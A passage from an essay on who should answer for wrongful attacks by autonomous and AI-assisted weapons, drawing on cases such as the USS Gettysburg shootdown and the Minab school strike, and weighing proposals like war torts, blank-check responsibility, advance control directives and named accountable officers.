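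The crew had mistaken the jets for cruise missiles. A ship can recognise friendly aircraft through a data link that shares their positions and an Identification Friend or Foe system, which sends a signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. Both had been unreliable for weeks. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the crew members on duty did not know the identification system wasn't working. The Navy later found related software problems across its fleet.

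This looks like the hidden defect in the truck case, but investigators did not accept it as an excuse for the captain, Justin Hodges. They wrote that his decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information available. They found that he had been able to understand and reduce the problems with both the equipment and the crew's skills, which means he could have known about them. This judgement about his responsibility goes well beyond the rule that a captain answers for the ship.

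Other people besides Hodges also had some control. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) adds that investigators found fault up and down the chain of command, where people missed warning signs, failed to speak up and relied too heavily on the ship's technology. Such overreliance in battle is an example of automation bias. After the first report of the attack, the officer on watch for the carrier group let almost five minutes pass without ordering anyone to cease fire. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group and had not helped plan that day's strikes. Investigators acknowledged that some decisions that limited Hodges's options were beyond his control.

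The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, accepted part of the blame in writing. "I failed to effectively assess the total risk accumulated" in the group, he wrote, given its equipment and training. This is more specific than McKenzie's statement, because Wikoff identified something he could have done and didn't. Degraded equipment, rushed training and a tired crew may each seem tolerable until somebody assesses their combined risk, and the same problem arises when five offices each approve one part of a weapon.

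It is unclear what consequences anyone faced. Some reports say the Navy "relieved" Hodges in January 2025, which could mean he was dismissed. But the U.S. Navy's *Gettysburg Holds At-Sea Change of Command Ceremony* (2025) uses the word in its routine sense, for one captain taking over from another, and does not mention the shootdown. The Washington Times (2025) notes that Hodges had completed a standard two-year tour and that the censored report does not reveal whether the Navy removed him for cause. By contrast, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) states that the Navy removed the Truman's captain because it had lost confidence in him after a collision in February.

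The Navy says it took "accountability actions" against all the operators involved, but it will not disclose them. A senior officer told reporters, "I don't feel an obligation to publish those results to the world." The operators may have answered to their superiors, but the public cannot check. Investigators found that members of the aircrew had shared accounts of the incident because they saw little accountability and no action to prevent a repeat. The Navy did eventually address the causes, spending more than $55 million on correcting faults in Aegis and starting 15 training initiatives.

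### An unfinished inquiry into an AI-assisted strike

Much less official evidence exists about strikes in which AI helped to choose the target. The most important recent case is the attack on a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026. A United Nations fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States carried out the strike and had not done everything feasible to verify the target (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). The mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile (Gulf News, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*). It counted 157 dead, 123 of them children.

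"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply, and a finding about a state does not establish what any particular officer knew. The US government rejected the report. President Donald Trump had said in June that "mistakes are made", and the head of Central Command had told Congress that the attack "correlated" with a US strike, but neither statement named anyone who would be held accountable.

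EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had not published its investigation of the Minab school strike by late October. No official finding has established what part AI played. Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility and that Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, had recommended it as a target. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites other unnamed sources who blame people. Both accounts could be true, because an outdated record can mislead both a program and the officer who checks its output. Nobody has reported that Maven launched the attack, so even if investigators confirm its role, the strike would still be human-directed.

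### Where the two matched

The table compares who answered for each completed case with who seems to have deserved blame. Ramos's case is the only one without a published inquiry.

| Case | Type of attack | Main causes identified | Who accepted it publicly | Known consequences | Did accountability match responsibility? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Human-directed, with automated tracking | Crew misread correct data under stress; Iran also at fault | Rogers, while defending the decision | No lasting punishment; the state paid the families | Partly. The captain answered to an inquiry, but those who made the errors faced little consequence |
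| Patriots, 2003 | Supervised; the F/A-18 launch was reportedly automatic | For the Tornado, broad criteria, training, missing equipment and failed identification | Apparently no officer | No known punishment; the Defense Science Board urged more human control | Poorly. Much of the fault lay with people who planned and equipped the batteries, and none of them is known to have answered for it |
| Kabul, 2021 | Human-directed, with a remotely piloted drone | Errors, poor communication and confirmation bias | McKenzie | No punishment; the Pentagon offered payments | Poorly. The general who accepted accountability had not made the errors |
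| Gettysburg, 2024 | Human-directed, with automated tracking | Captain's unreasonable decision, faulty equipment and weak training | Wikoff, for misjudging the total risk | Undisclosed action against personnel; repairs and retraining | Partly, as far as outsiders can tell. Investigators blamed people who had some control |
| Ramos, 2009 | Human-directed, with no autonomous weapon | By Ramos's account, mistaken reports from several sources | Ramos | None mentioned | In part. The person who decided accepted accountability, but blame may not have been fair |

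These cases are poor evidence of how often autonomous weapons would make mistakes. All are American, and investigators had an unusual amount to work with, such as recorded data, surviving crews and, in Kabul, a house that journalists could visit. An attack that leaves no witnesses or records is unlikely to produce a detailed inquiry. After the Zaporizhzhia strike, for example, the published evidence came from the side under attack.

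These cases also don't settle whether people or machines make better decisions. A computer that relied on the Vincennes's altitude data would not have classified the airliner as descending, although it might still have misidentified the plane because of the military identification signal. In the Tornado case, the computer made the first mistake, and a more sceptical crew might have saved the plane.

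These cases show how much the search for blame depends on having a person near the end of the process. Investigators could ask Rogers and Hodges what they believed when they decided to fire, and compare that with what they should have known. If a loitering munition attacks a truck three hours after launch, nobody will have formed a belief about that truck. Investigators would have to examine the launch order, the test results and the criteria for recognising a launcher, much as the British board did for the Tornado. That board found many causes, but they were spread among so many people that there was no obvious individual to hold responsible.

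## Should accountability require responsibility?

When an inquiry finds many causes and no obvious culprit, the army can still hold the commander accountable for the incident. Some people object that accountability should require responsibility, which could mean either of two rules.

Under the blame rule, it is wrong to blame or punish people for something they were not responsible for. Under the launch rule, nobody should authorise an autonomous weapon for a mission unless the person who will answer for its attacks will also be responsible for them.

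An army can obey the blame rule by excusing the commander after the munition has hit the truck. It need not change the munitions, their task or the chain of command, so another officer may be in the same position a week later. The launch rule applies before anything has gone wrong, so the army cannot obey it by excusing the commander afterwards. It would have to change the weapon, give it a narrower task or change the command arrangements, for instance by letting the commander see the test results and postpone the launch.

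Commanders can still be held accountable under either rule. An officer who takes over a badly run ammunition depot can owe the general an explanation when a shell explodes, because having to explain something is neither blame nor punishment. It is less clear whether losing a command is a punishment. A general may remove an officer to give a shaken unit a fresh start, without suggesting any fault, but if everyone assumes the officer was at fault, the removal works as a punishment.

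If the launch rule required someone who would deserve blame for every wrongful death, no weapon could pass, since even an ordinary missile can have a hidden flaw that kills a bystander through nobody's fault. A more sensible version requires the person who will be held accountable to know roughly what harm the weapon might do and how likely it is, and to have enough control to limit or cancel the launch. That person would then deserve blame for a reckless launch and credit for a careful one. Nobody would deserve blame for the deaths still caused by defects that no careful check could find.

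### Fairness to the commander

Crootof's 2016 article *War Torts*, which proposes making states pay for such attacks, gives a moral argument for the blame rule. A criminal conviction condemns someone morally, so it would be unjust to convict a person for an attack they neither intended nor recklessly risked. Crootof also thinks convicting people for carelessness would be unworkable. Deadly accidents are common in war, and if carelessness were enough, "every commander would be a war criminal". Prosecutors would then choose cases for political reasons or bring none.

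This objection is mostly about stigma. Crootof notes that the few crimes that require no fault, such as traffic violations, carry relatively little stigma. Requiring an officer to write a report about a blameless accident is not much of an injustice either.

Fairness is a weaker reason for the launch rule. An army that always excused blameless commanders would treat them fairly, however unpredictable its weapons were. But armies may not always excuse them, because organisations tend to blame the person nearest the event. Some people also blame themselves for deaths they could not have prevented. An army that knows this wrongs an officer to some degree if it gives them a weapon whose dangers they cannot judge, even if it intends to be lenient.

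### Pressure on the people who can change the result

Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) gives deterrence as one purpose of punishing individuals. Punishment is meant to discourage both the offender and others who see what happened from doing the same thing. Deterrence can only work on people who could act differently.

Suppose another month of trials would have exposed the fault that made the munitions attack farm trucks. The test office could have ordered those trials, but the commander could not. If only the commander is penalized when a munition hits a truck, the test office has no new reason to run the extra trials, and the next commander will receive munitions with the same fault.

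The law professor Geoffrey Corn has proposed "procurement responsibility", which would make the officials who buy a weapon answer for foreseeable failures in its review. Crootof objects that this amounts to punishing criminal negligence. It is also hard to justify convicting an official for carelessness with one kind of weapon when the same carelessness with another kind, causing the same harm, would bring no charge. But Crootof's objection is to criminal conviction, and an army could instead record the failure in the official's file, or take the cost of the damage out of the office's budget, without convicting anyone of a war crime.

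This reason supports the launch rule better than fairness does, because excusing the commander doesn't change the test office's incentives. The army could satisfy the rule by giving the commander more power over the launch, or by holding the officials who already have that power accountable for it.

### Finding the real cause

*Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), Bo's reply to Heller, argues that mistaken attacks by autonomous weapons are likely to result from a series of linked errors, some human and some mechanical. Bo therefore wants accountability to cover the whole system of people and machines. An inquiry that ends once the officer who ordered the launch has explained it will miss most of these errors.

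Filler, writing for DKI APCSS, blames institutions more directly. Artillery, strategic bombing and long-range missiles had already distanced people who use force from its consequences, and Filler sees AI as accelerating that trend without changing its morality. Filler attributes any accountability gap to "deliberate or negligent institutional choice", not to the technology itself. This view favors the launch rule, since institutions can make different choices. But it is too broad if "accountability gap" includes harm for which nobody deserves blame, such as harm from a fault that five careful test offices missed.

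Investigators can find the cause of a failure without deciding who was responsible. Safety investigators in civil aviation work this way, partly because witnesses who fear punishment say less. A similar inquiry could trace the truck's loss to the munition's training images while leaving somebody else to decide who was to blame. This is a reason to separate the two questions during an investigation, but it isn't an objection to the launch rule, because an officer who had to understand the risks beforehand can tell investigators which ones they accepted.

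### What the driver's family could learn

Human Rights Watch also argues that punishing a guilty person gives victims the satisfaction of seeing someone condemned for the harm they suffered, and that it can discourage them from blaming a whole people and help reconciliation. All of this depends on punishing the right person. If the army punishes an officer who could not have known about the weapon's fault, the victim's family may feel satisfied, but only because they wrongly believe the officer was to blame.

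When nobody was at fault, the army can truthfully tell the family that the death was an accident. Some families will find that hard to accept, particularly from the army that caused it. They could still ask who decided that the danger to people like the driver was acceptable, and why. Excusing the commander does not ensure that anyone can answer. Under the launch rule, someone would at least have known the danger and been free to decide against launching. This matters to people who, like Sparrow, think that respect for the dead requires somebody to take responsibility for killing them.

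In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (*Ethics & International Affairs*, September 2026), the political theorist Elke Schwarz makes a related argument. Schwarz traces "responsibility" to the Latin for pledging something in return, which implies answering to another person. On this view, those who use force responsibly must treat everyone it affects as a human being, not a data point. In the terms used here, this combines accountability to the people harmed with a moral attitude towards them.

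Schwarz criticises "responsible AI", a label that armed forces and researchers attach to design methods, tests and policies. Schwarz considers this work important but thinks it centres on whether a system complies with the law, and not everything lawful is ethical. Schwarz warns that rallying around such an "elastic moniker" could weaken ethical thinking about what these technologies do in war. A ministry could have a responsible-AI policy and office, and a certificate for every munition, without anyone having asked whether these farmers should face this danger.

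The criticism seems right about the label, which can make responsibility sound like a property of the software. It is less persuasive as a reason to value the tests less. A commander who wants to treat the farmers as human beings has to know how often the munitions mistake a farm truck for a launcher, and can learn that only through the technical work that Schwarz finds too narrow. An army could also reduce the launch rule to a formality by having each commander sign a form stating "I understand the risks".

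Schwarz would ask the larger question of whether current choices are likely to lead to a more violent future, rather than how to make weapons comply with the law. The launch rule can't settle that question, because an attack can be wrong even when someone is fully responsible for it. For example, a commander who understands a weapon perfectly and sends it to kill everyone in a village is fully responsible for a massacre.

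### Caution without fault

The argument for keeping accountability separate from responsibility is that people take more care when excuses don't help. If commanders can avoid all consequences by showing that their paperwork was in order, they will make sure that it is. Having to explain any driver's death to a superior, even when they are not at fault, also gives them a reason to ask whether the mission needs these munitions at all.

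In *War Torts*, Crootof draws a similar point from the economics of accident law. A company that is liable only for carelessness can protect itself by taking the standard precautions, even if it had no good reason to do something dangerous. If it must pay for all the damage it causes, it also has to consider how often to engage in the dangerous activity. Such a rule also helps with weapons, because fault is hard to prove when the evidence lies in a complex machine. A commander who is held accountable regardless of fault also gains little by not learning how the weapon works.

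These are good reasons for command accountability, which both rules allow, but weaker reasons for punishing blameless people. Knowing that they will have to answer to a general may be enough to make commanders check the roads. Threatening them with prison even if they are blameless might make them more careful, but it would be unjust. Neither kind of pressure helps if headquarters has ordered the launch and the commander cannot lawfully refuse or change it.

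### Making the state pay

Crootof proposes that states should have to answer for "war torts", meaning serious violations of the law of armed conflict, whether or not any individual is guilty. In ordinary law, a tort is a civil wrong, such as careless driving, for which the injured person can claim damages. The same attack could be both a war crime and a war tort, just as a punch can be both a crime and a tort. Crootof thinks that people now call nearly every violation a "war crime", which implies that someone must be morally guilty and draws attention away from the state.

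Liability for autonomous weapons would be strict, so the driver's family would not have to prove that anyone was careless. The state could defend itself by proving that the victim had knowingly taken an unreasonable risk. Courts already apply strict liability to some lawful but dangerous activities, such as keeping a dangerous animal. Crootof argues that autonomous weapons belong in the same category, because some risk of serious harm remains however carefully people use them.

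Crootof prefers to make the state liable because it has the money and is best placed to decide how its weapons work and how often to use them. A liable state would also have more reason to protect its weapons against hackers, since it would have to pay for attacks by hacked weapons too. Part of the legal foundation already exists, because states must make reparation for violations of international law that are attributable to them. *Military artificial intelligence and the principle of distinction* (2022) argues that military AI creates difficulties for individual responsibility but no unique ones for "state responsibility". State responsibility is a form of accountability, because it legally requires the state to answer for a wrong and repair it.

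States may be more willing to pay than to accept blame. The United States offered compensation shortly after it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, but would not admit fault. It also paid about $32 million between 2001 and early 2007 to civilians injured in Afghanistan and Iraq and to the families of those killed. These payments were voluntary, however, and states may not want courts to decide whom they must pay. Environmental law is a discouraging precedent, since governments have negotiated more than a dozen treaties on liability for cross-border damage, but few have entered into force. Crootof replies that after a disaster caused by an autonomous weapon, the public will demand that someone answer for it, and that without tort liability, courts would probably stretch criminal law. That may happen, but public anger over the 2021 Kabul strike led to an offer of payments and no punishment.

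The 2016 proposal might not help the truck driver's family, because it covers only serious violations. If the commander took proper precautions and the munition made a mistake, the attack may have been lawful. *War Hazards Compensation for Civilians* (Hathaway and Squires, 2026) explains that states owe civilians no compensation for lawful harm, and that victims of unlawful attacks often receive none either. Crootof's 2022 article, also called *War Torts*, therefore extended the idea to all acts in armed conflict that harm civilians, lawful or not.

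Someone would have to run a war torts system. Crootof writes in *Implementing War Torts* (2023) that states now regularly set up separate bodies for particular crises, such as the proposed International Claims Commission for Ukraine. These bodies help only the people within their limited jurisdiction, who tend to be politically popular. In *The Case for War Torts*, published in Lawfare, Crootof calls for a permanent institution instead. The 2016 article suggested that independent lawyers could bring cases for people who cannot afford to sue a state, or whose own government would rather not sue.

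Ronen warns in *Avoid or compensate* that compensation without fault would probably upset the balance of power and interests in the laws of war. This could happen if states paid the same for lawful and unlawful harm, because they would have less financial reason to distinguish them. A defender might also be more tempted to place launchers near farms if the attacker had to compensate for every farmer killed. Charging more for unlawful harm would be a fairly simple remedy for the first problem. The second is harder to solve without making the farmers bear the loss for what the defender did.

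The price also has to be high enough to deter. Crootof quotes the legal scholar John Coffee's remark that "tort law prices, while criminal law prohibits". The Iran Air settlement came to somewhat more than $200,000 per victim. On the wide mission over busy farmland, a commander could expect two wrong attacks. If each killed one driver, compensation at that rate would be at most about half a million dollars, and many armed forces would gladly pay that to destroy five missile launchers. The money might also come from the national treasury rather than from anyone who could improve the munitions, and then the test office would have no more reason than before to run another month of trials.

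War torts would still support a family when nobody was at fault, which blaming an officer cannot do. They are also compatible with the blame rule. But they would not ensure that anyone understood the danger before the launch, so a state could pay every claim promptly and keep breaking the launch rule.

### Signing a blank check

Some philosophers have tried to satisfy both rules by having a person agree in advance to take the blame. Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, call this "blank check" responsibility. A person of high military or political standing would publicly accept responsibility for whatever the weapons did, even if they had no other connection to a particular attack. In exchange, they would enjoy the prestige of high office.

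Champagne and Tonkens compare assigning responsibility by consent to the way words get their meanings. Nothing in nature links the word "chair" to chairs, but people can create the link by agreeing on it. They admit that blaming someone with no causal connection to the harm resembles scapegoating, but argue that informed consent distinguishes their proposal from it. They don't endorse using such weapons. Their proposal is meant for machines that choose their own goals but cannot suffer, as in Sparrow's argument, so it doesn't cover the loitering munitions.

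*A Comparative Defense of Self-initiated Prospective Moral Answerability for Autonomous Robot harm* (2023) extends the idea to all autonomous robots and compares it with the alternatives. The table shows the paper's four ways of choosing a person to answer for the harm, with examples from the truck case. The paper rejects a further option, treating the robot as if it cared about blame.

| | Before the attack | After the attack |
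|---|---|---|
| **The person volunteers** | Blank check: a general signs for the munitions and everything they may do | Martyr: a general who had no part in the launch steps forward to take the blame |
| **Other people choose the person** | Framing: headquarters puts an officer's name on the order without asking | Scapegoat: the army picks an officer once the driver is dead |

The blank check is the fairest of the four. It is also the best deterrent, because the signer knows the consequences before the launch and can refuse. By these labels, the general who called himself "fully responsible" for the Kabul strike looks more like a martyr, and the officer who has to launch on someone else's orders looks a little like someone who has been framed.

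However, consent does not seem to create fault. Champagne and Tonkens quote a reply by the philosopher Kiener, who agrees that people can take on some responsibility by declaring it but insists that genuine blame requires fault. They answer that the signer is connected to the harm, since the robot would never have acted if nobody had vouched for it. They think this indirect fault is enough when nobody is more directly at fault.

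But the same connection exists whenever anyone launches a weapon, and it does not make careful people blameworthy. If the launch was reckless, the general who signed for the munitions deserves blame for approving it, with or without the declaration. If it was careful and justified, the general made a promise by signing but did nothing wrong.

The signature works more like a loan guarantee. If a woman guarantees her brother's loan and he stops paying, the bank can collect from her. She owes the money because she agreed to, even though her brother is the one who defaulted. In the same way, the general can owe the family an apology, an explanation or compensation. Punishment does not transfer like this, and a court would not let her serve her brother's prison sentence even if she offered.

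Kiener's own view fits this better. He argues that people can make themselves morally answerable for harm caused by AI, before or after it occurs, without accepting blame. In the terms used here, a person can volunteer for accountability but not for responsibility. A blank check is therefore a way to choose who will answer, and it satisfies the launch rule only if the signer also understands and controls the risk. Armies would have to guard against the possibility that the officers most willing to sign are those who have thought least about what could go wrong.

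### The moral gambit

The philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard ask more of the person who accepts responsibility. They want responsibility to be "meaningful", which rules out assigning it to someone merely because of their rank. The assignment must be justified and fair, and the person must accept praise or blame as a judgement of their own character. They start from the traditional view that responsibility requires an intention, a causal connection to the result, an understanding of the likely effects, and a choice.

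Unpredictable weapons make most of these conditions hard to meet. Taddeo and Blanchard propose a "moral gambit" as a solution. The people who design, develop or deploy the weapon know that it may do something nobody foresaw. They do everything they can to prevent harm, go ahead in the hope that nothing goes wrong, and accept moral responsibility if it does. Nobody can order them to do this or make it part of their job, whereas Champagne and Tonkens would make the blank check part of an office.

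Taddeo and Blanchard also describe what an armed force owes to people who take the gambit. It should buy systems whose workings people can interpret, assess how predictable those systems are, and make sure that whoever decides whether to use them understands the technology and the place where it will operate. It should promptly give that person information about the weapon, audit its weapons, and have a procedure for correcting mistakes and making amends.

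Meeting these demands would do much to satisfy the launch rule, whether or not one accepts the gambit. A commander with that information and a free choice would be responsible for the launch in the ordinary way. Promising also to accept blame for unforeseeable outcomes has the same weakness as the blank check, and it is no substitute for knowing how likely the weapon is to kill a truck driver.

Taddeo and Blanchard would allow the gambit only for non-lethal weapons, which they define by purpose. A weapon meant to disable equipment can count as non-lethal if its users have reduced the risk of accidental deaths as far as possible. Munitions that explode against crewed missile launchers could hardly count. They consider the gambit wrong for lethal weapons, even if somebody is willing to take it, because it risks other people's lives. Civilians are immune from attack, and soldiers who accept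 the danger of being killed in war expect their enemies to kill them on purpose, not through a machine's unintended behaviour.

Taddeo and Blanchard's objection is too broad if it forbids every risk of unintended killing, since it would then rule out artillery as well. But artillery officers can estimate how many shells will stray and how far, and compare that risk with the importance of the target. The objection is much stronger against a weapon whose users cannot make such an estimate. In that case, it is an objection to uncertainty about the size of the risk, and that uncertainty depends on how the weapon was tested and how widely it is allowed to act, as well as on whether it is autonomous.

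### Would armed forces enforce the promise?

The philosopher Bartlomiej Chomanski doubts that real institutions would make the gambit meaningful. He imagines Jay, a high-ranking officer who accepts responsibility for a weapon that then causes serious damage. Chomanski proposes that if Jay is morally responsible, he should normally face some adverse consequence, though not necessarily a legal one. This principle differs from the blame rule, which forbids blaming Jay if he is not responsible but does not require anyone to act if he is.

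Chomanski expects that nothing much would happen to Jay. He sees the lack of punishment for the Kabul strike as part of a pattern, and cites a 2014 Amnesty International report on civilian deaths in Afghanistan, which found that the US military justice system relied heavily on soldiers' own accounts. Commanders decided whether a case went to trial, even when their own judgement was in question. Outside pressure is weak because voters and politicians know little about military operations. Chomanski cites research that found only ten reporters covered the Pentagon full-time in 2010. If officers expect leniency, they risk nothing by making their promises, and they may use autonomous weapons too often.

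He also worries that, if the system worked, a commander who had personally accepted the blame for a weapon might hold it back for fear that something would go wrong. Critics see a similar problem at the US Food and Drug Administration, which they say approves drugs too slowly because people blame it for a dangerous drug but not for deaths caused by delay. In the early 1980s, the agency's reviewers were ready to approve genetically engineered human insulin after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. A supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign, because such a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong.

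Suppose that launching the munitions carries a 2 per cent chance of killing one truck driver, and that leaving them on the ground carries a 1 per cent chance that the launchers shoot down a plane with 100 people aboard. On average, launching would lead to 0.02 deaths and waiting would lead to one, but a commander who would suffer for the driver's death and not for the loss of the plane has a personal reason to wait.

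The evidence for leniency is weaker than it looks. The outcome after Kabul may have been fair, since an army that followed the blame rule would often punish nobody. Also, nobody in that case had made a public promise beforehand. Chomanski accepts that Jay might blame himself and that outsiders might blame him, and they could cite a signed promise in doing so. Armed forces can also be strict when they want to be, as the US Navy was when it removed the captain of the Harry S. Truman after a collision. They may be less strict when the victims are foreign civilians, which would be a reason to have outsiders conduct part of the inquiry.

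Excessive caution is a more serious problem for accountability without fault than for the blame rule. If an army blames commanders only for launches that were unjustified on the evidence they had, a fair inquiry would not blame the commander who launches to protect the plane, even if a driver dies. A commander who waits without good reason should have to explain that too. Chomanski does not reject the gambit. He wants people to compare proposals by how often each would lead commanders to use a weapon wrongly and how often to hold one back when they should have used it. Nobody has collected such figures for autonomous weapons.

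### What if the unpredictable weapon is safer?

The launch rule could lead to more deaths. Crootof cites the legal scholars Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, who argue that the abstract principle of individual accountability isn't worth giving up the concrete benefits of more autonomous weapons. Suppose the munitions would kill one civilian on average, where an artillery barrage would kill five. It would be perverse to choose the barrage because its commander would be easier to blame.

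But somebody has to know these figures to make the argument. A commander who knows that the munitions will probably kill far fewer civilians than the barrage, and who is free to choose between them, has the foresight and control that the launch rule requires. If nobody has good evidence about how many civilians the munitions would kill, nobody can justifiably say that they are safer. The launch rule therefore seldom conflicts with using a weapon that people have good reason to believe is safer.

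The conflict is real when someone has the figures but the person who will be held accountable does not. The test office may know that the munitions are much safer than artillery over farmland, while the commander has seen only the word "approved". Launching could then be the right decision, but the commander couldn't know that. Under the launch rule, the army would have to either give the commander the figures and a real choice, or hold an official who already has both accountable for the attack.

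In an emergency, there may be no time to give a commander test results or the authority to act on them, and it would be hard to insist on both while launchers were firing at planes full of evacuees. Most missions leave enough time to send the commander a page of test results. Granting the authority to act on them is harder, because headquarters would have to accept that some officers will decide not to launch after reading them.

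## How could the two be tied together in practice?

The launch rule requires the commander to have knowledge and control before the launch. After a wrong attack, somebody must also answer for it, and the people at fault must face real consequences. Most proposals provide only some of these four things. A proposal that provides a duty to answer is easy to mistake for one that provides control, because both can end with an officer signing a form.

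### The control that command requires

Diplomats have long disagreed about what "meaningful human control" over a weapon means. The American delegation in Geneva complained that the phrase "obscures rather than clarifies" the real difficulties. Matthew Miller, in *Command Responsibility* (2021), proposes defining it as the control that responsible command requires. (This Miller is a US Army lawyer, not the philosopher who wrote about joint responsibility.) Commanders don't pull every trigger. They plan an operation, set its limits and supervise it, so a weapon's design should allow them to:

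- understand what the weapon can and cannot do, and explain this to their troops;
- limit at least where and when it operates;
- find out why it did something unexpected.

Miller imagines an autonomous weapon that hunts tanks and is slightly more likely than a person to mistake a civilian vehicle for one. The enemy's tanks travel on main roads, some of which pass through towns. The commander could confine the weapon to stretches of road far from the towns, use it when traffic is light, and set up roadblocks to keep civilians out. Helicopters with human pilots could cover the towns. To use the weapon nearer the towns, the commander might need to mark hospitals as off limits or have a person supervise it. If the mission needs a supervisor and the enemy may jam the link, the commander must be able to program the weapon beforehand to stop attacking if it loses contact.

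This definition provides a better basis for responsibility than a rule that a human must approve each attack, because it gives the commander control over decisions that a person has time to make. It also covers cases where the commander was misinformed. If a superior gave the commander false information about the weapon's reliability, Miller would consider disciplining the superior for poor training. The commander could still be liable if they should have known better, since commanders have a duty to seek out reasonably available information.

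Miller concedes that no commander is liable for a weapon's first unforeseeable act, but argues that this can happen only once, because afterwards everyone is on notice. That overestimates how quickly people would learn of a fault. On an unmonitored mission over a wide area, a hidden fault could cause 20 wrong attacks before anyone was on notice, and if a different fault appeared the next month, commanders would again have had no notice of it.

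Miller also relies on criminal liability for what commanders should have known, but this liability may be hard to establish even for a commander who has read the test results. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* cites the 2004 appeal of the Bosnian Croat commander Tihomir Blaškić, in which judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal rejected a negligence standard and held that "knowledge of any kind of risk, however low, does not suffice". The Rome Statute's wording is broader, but a prosecutor would still need to prove more than that the commander knew the munitions sometimes made mistakes.

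### Deciding in advance

Miller describes what a weapon must allow a commander to do, and Devitt proposes a procedure for doing it. In Devitt's "advance control directive", a commander would decide beforehand what a weapon may do during a period when nobody can intervene. This resembles an advance care directive, in which patients state which treatments they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves.

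The commander would first rehearse the mission in simulation with lawyers, engineers and other experts. They would slow down events that happen too fast for people to follow, and speed up long stretches when little happens. The directive would then list the missions it authorises, the terrain and weather it assumes, the risks the commander accepts and the records the weapon must keep. It would also separate the manufacturer's responsibility for functions it designed from the commander's responsibility for behaviour they authorised. Whoever signs the directive would need to know the weapon in detail, while more senior officers would need a summary of the main decision points.

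The rehearsals probably matter more than the signature. Devitt wants commanders to practise reasoning about probabilities and to see risks as ranges, which show how firm the evidence is. "Between 0.2 and 20 wrong attacks" is a much better warning than "about two". Commanders would also learn to distrust a sensor's confidence, since it may report a 95 per cent probability that an object is an enemy truck when the object is a cardboard decoy.

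The medical comparison also gives the best reason for doubt. Devitt acknowledges ample evidence that advance care directives don't improve the outcomes that matter, because a dying patient's condition changes quickly and few families can discuss every possibility in enough depth. War is no easier to predict. Devitt replies that people can restrict a machine to functions they can plan for, and that the machine won't later depart from the agreement. This seems right for one of Devitt's examples, robots that search tunnels for trapped miners, but it is less reassuring over farmland, where the traffic can change within an hour.

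Another limit of the comparison is that patients accept risks to their own bodies, while a commander accepts them on behalf of a truck driver who hasn't agreed to them. The directive can therefore show who judged the risk and on what evidence, but it can't justify the risk as a patient's consent does.

### Orders that a machine can check

A written directive does not physically stop a munition from leaving its area. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose pairing paragraphs of a mission plan with rules that a chip inside the machine can enforce. In their fictional example, a search-and-rescue drone flies through mountains where it is likely to lose its radio link. The chip checks each manoeuvre against the rules and blocks any that break them, with or without the link. The drone may act only within limits the planners set, and it provides a record of its decisions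 when contact returns.

A register would link each system to the officer accountable for it and to the version of the software that lawyers reviewed, so that later changes would be visible. For some kinds of attack, several officers' systems would have to agree before the weapon could fire. Blycha and colleagues leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper and have not yet tested the scheme empirically.

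For the loitering munitions, such a chip could enforce some limits much better than others. It needs only a clock and the munition's position to keep the munition inside a 10-square-kilometre area until two o'clock. But to enforce "attack only air-defence vehicles", it has to rely on the same recognition software that mistakes farm trucks for launchers. If the software labels a truck a launcher, the chip will permit the attack and record that the attack complied with the order.

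The record may not show the mistake either. For each decision, the system stores a digest of the input. Investigators can use this short code to prove that nobody has altered an image, but they cannot recreate the image from it. Planners can require a fuller "black box" recording, but a munition that explodes on impact will probably destroy the recording, and jamming may prevent the munition from transmitting the images first. Investigators would then know exactly which officer authorised the mission but very little about why the driver died, which would make it even more tempting to blame that officer.

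### Making the certifiers answer

The commander usually learns about the recognition software from the people who tested and approved it. In *AI Enabled Weapons*, the law professor Chris Jenks and the political theorist Heather Roff argue that commanders can't meet the "should have known" standard for AI-enabled systems that carry out many tasks within a mission. They propose "acquisition accountability" for officials who review weapons and certify them as lawful. If a certified weapon then caused violations that were objectively foreseeable, those officials could face criminal charges instead of the commander.

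They also want armed forces to teach commanders in what surroundings, and at what level of risk, they may use each system. Without this shared training, other officers would find it hard to judge whether a colleague had acted reasonably, for example in using a system over a wheat field at harvest time.

Acquisition accountability would place the consequences on the offices that had much of the control, such as the one that runs the trials. But Jenks and Roff present too stark a choice between officials and the commander, because both may have ignored the same warning. Criminal charges would also face Crootof's objection to punishing negligence, although an army could use milder penalties.

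Officials might protect themselves by certifying the munitions for very few conditions. For example, they could exclude use near farms, in rain, at dusk or where civilians may be present. A commander who needed to destroy launchers would then have to ignore the certificate, and blame would shift back down the chain of command. Officials should therefore have to state which conditions they tested and what error rate the results support, and answer for the accuracy of those statements.

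### Named officers in Australia and Britain

Australia already has rules for passing such information on. Under the Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026), an identifiable "Accountable Officer" answers for each AI capability at its current life-cycle stage. When the capability moves to another stage, for example from purchase into service, the outgoing officer must tell the next one about the risks, limitations and controls before accountability transfers, and the department must document the transfer. Officers can delegate authority but remain accountable, and everyone stays accountable for their own earlier contribution.

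This is a good answer to the problem of five offices that pass on only the word "approved". But the department's examples of Accountable Officers are capability managers, capability sponsors and design authorities, not commanders in the field. The handover might therefore stop one step before the person who launches the munitions. Accountable Officers must also "clearly document and accept" the risks, and the policy includes no right to refuse them.

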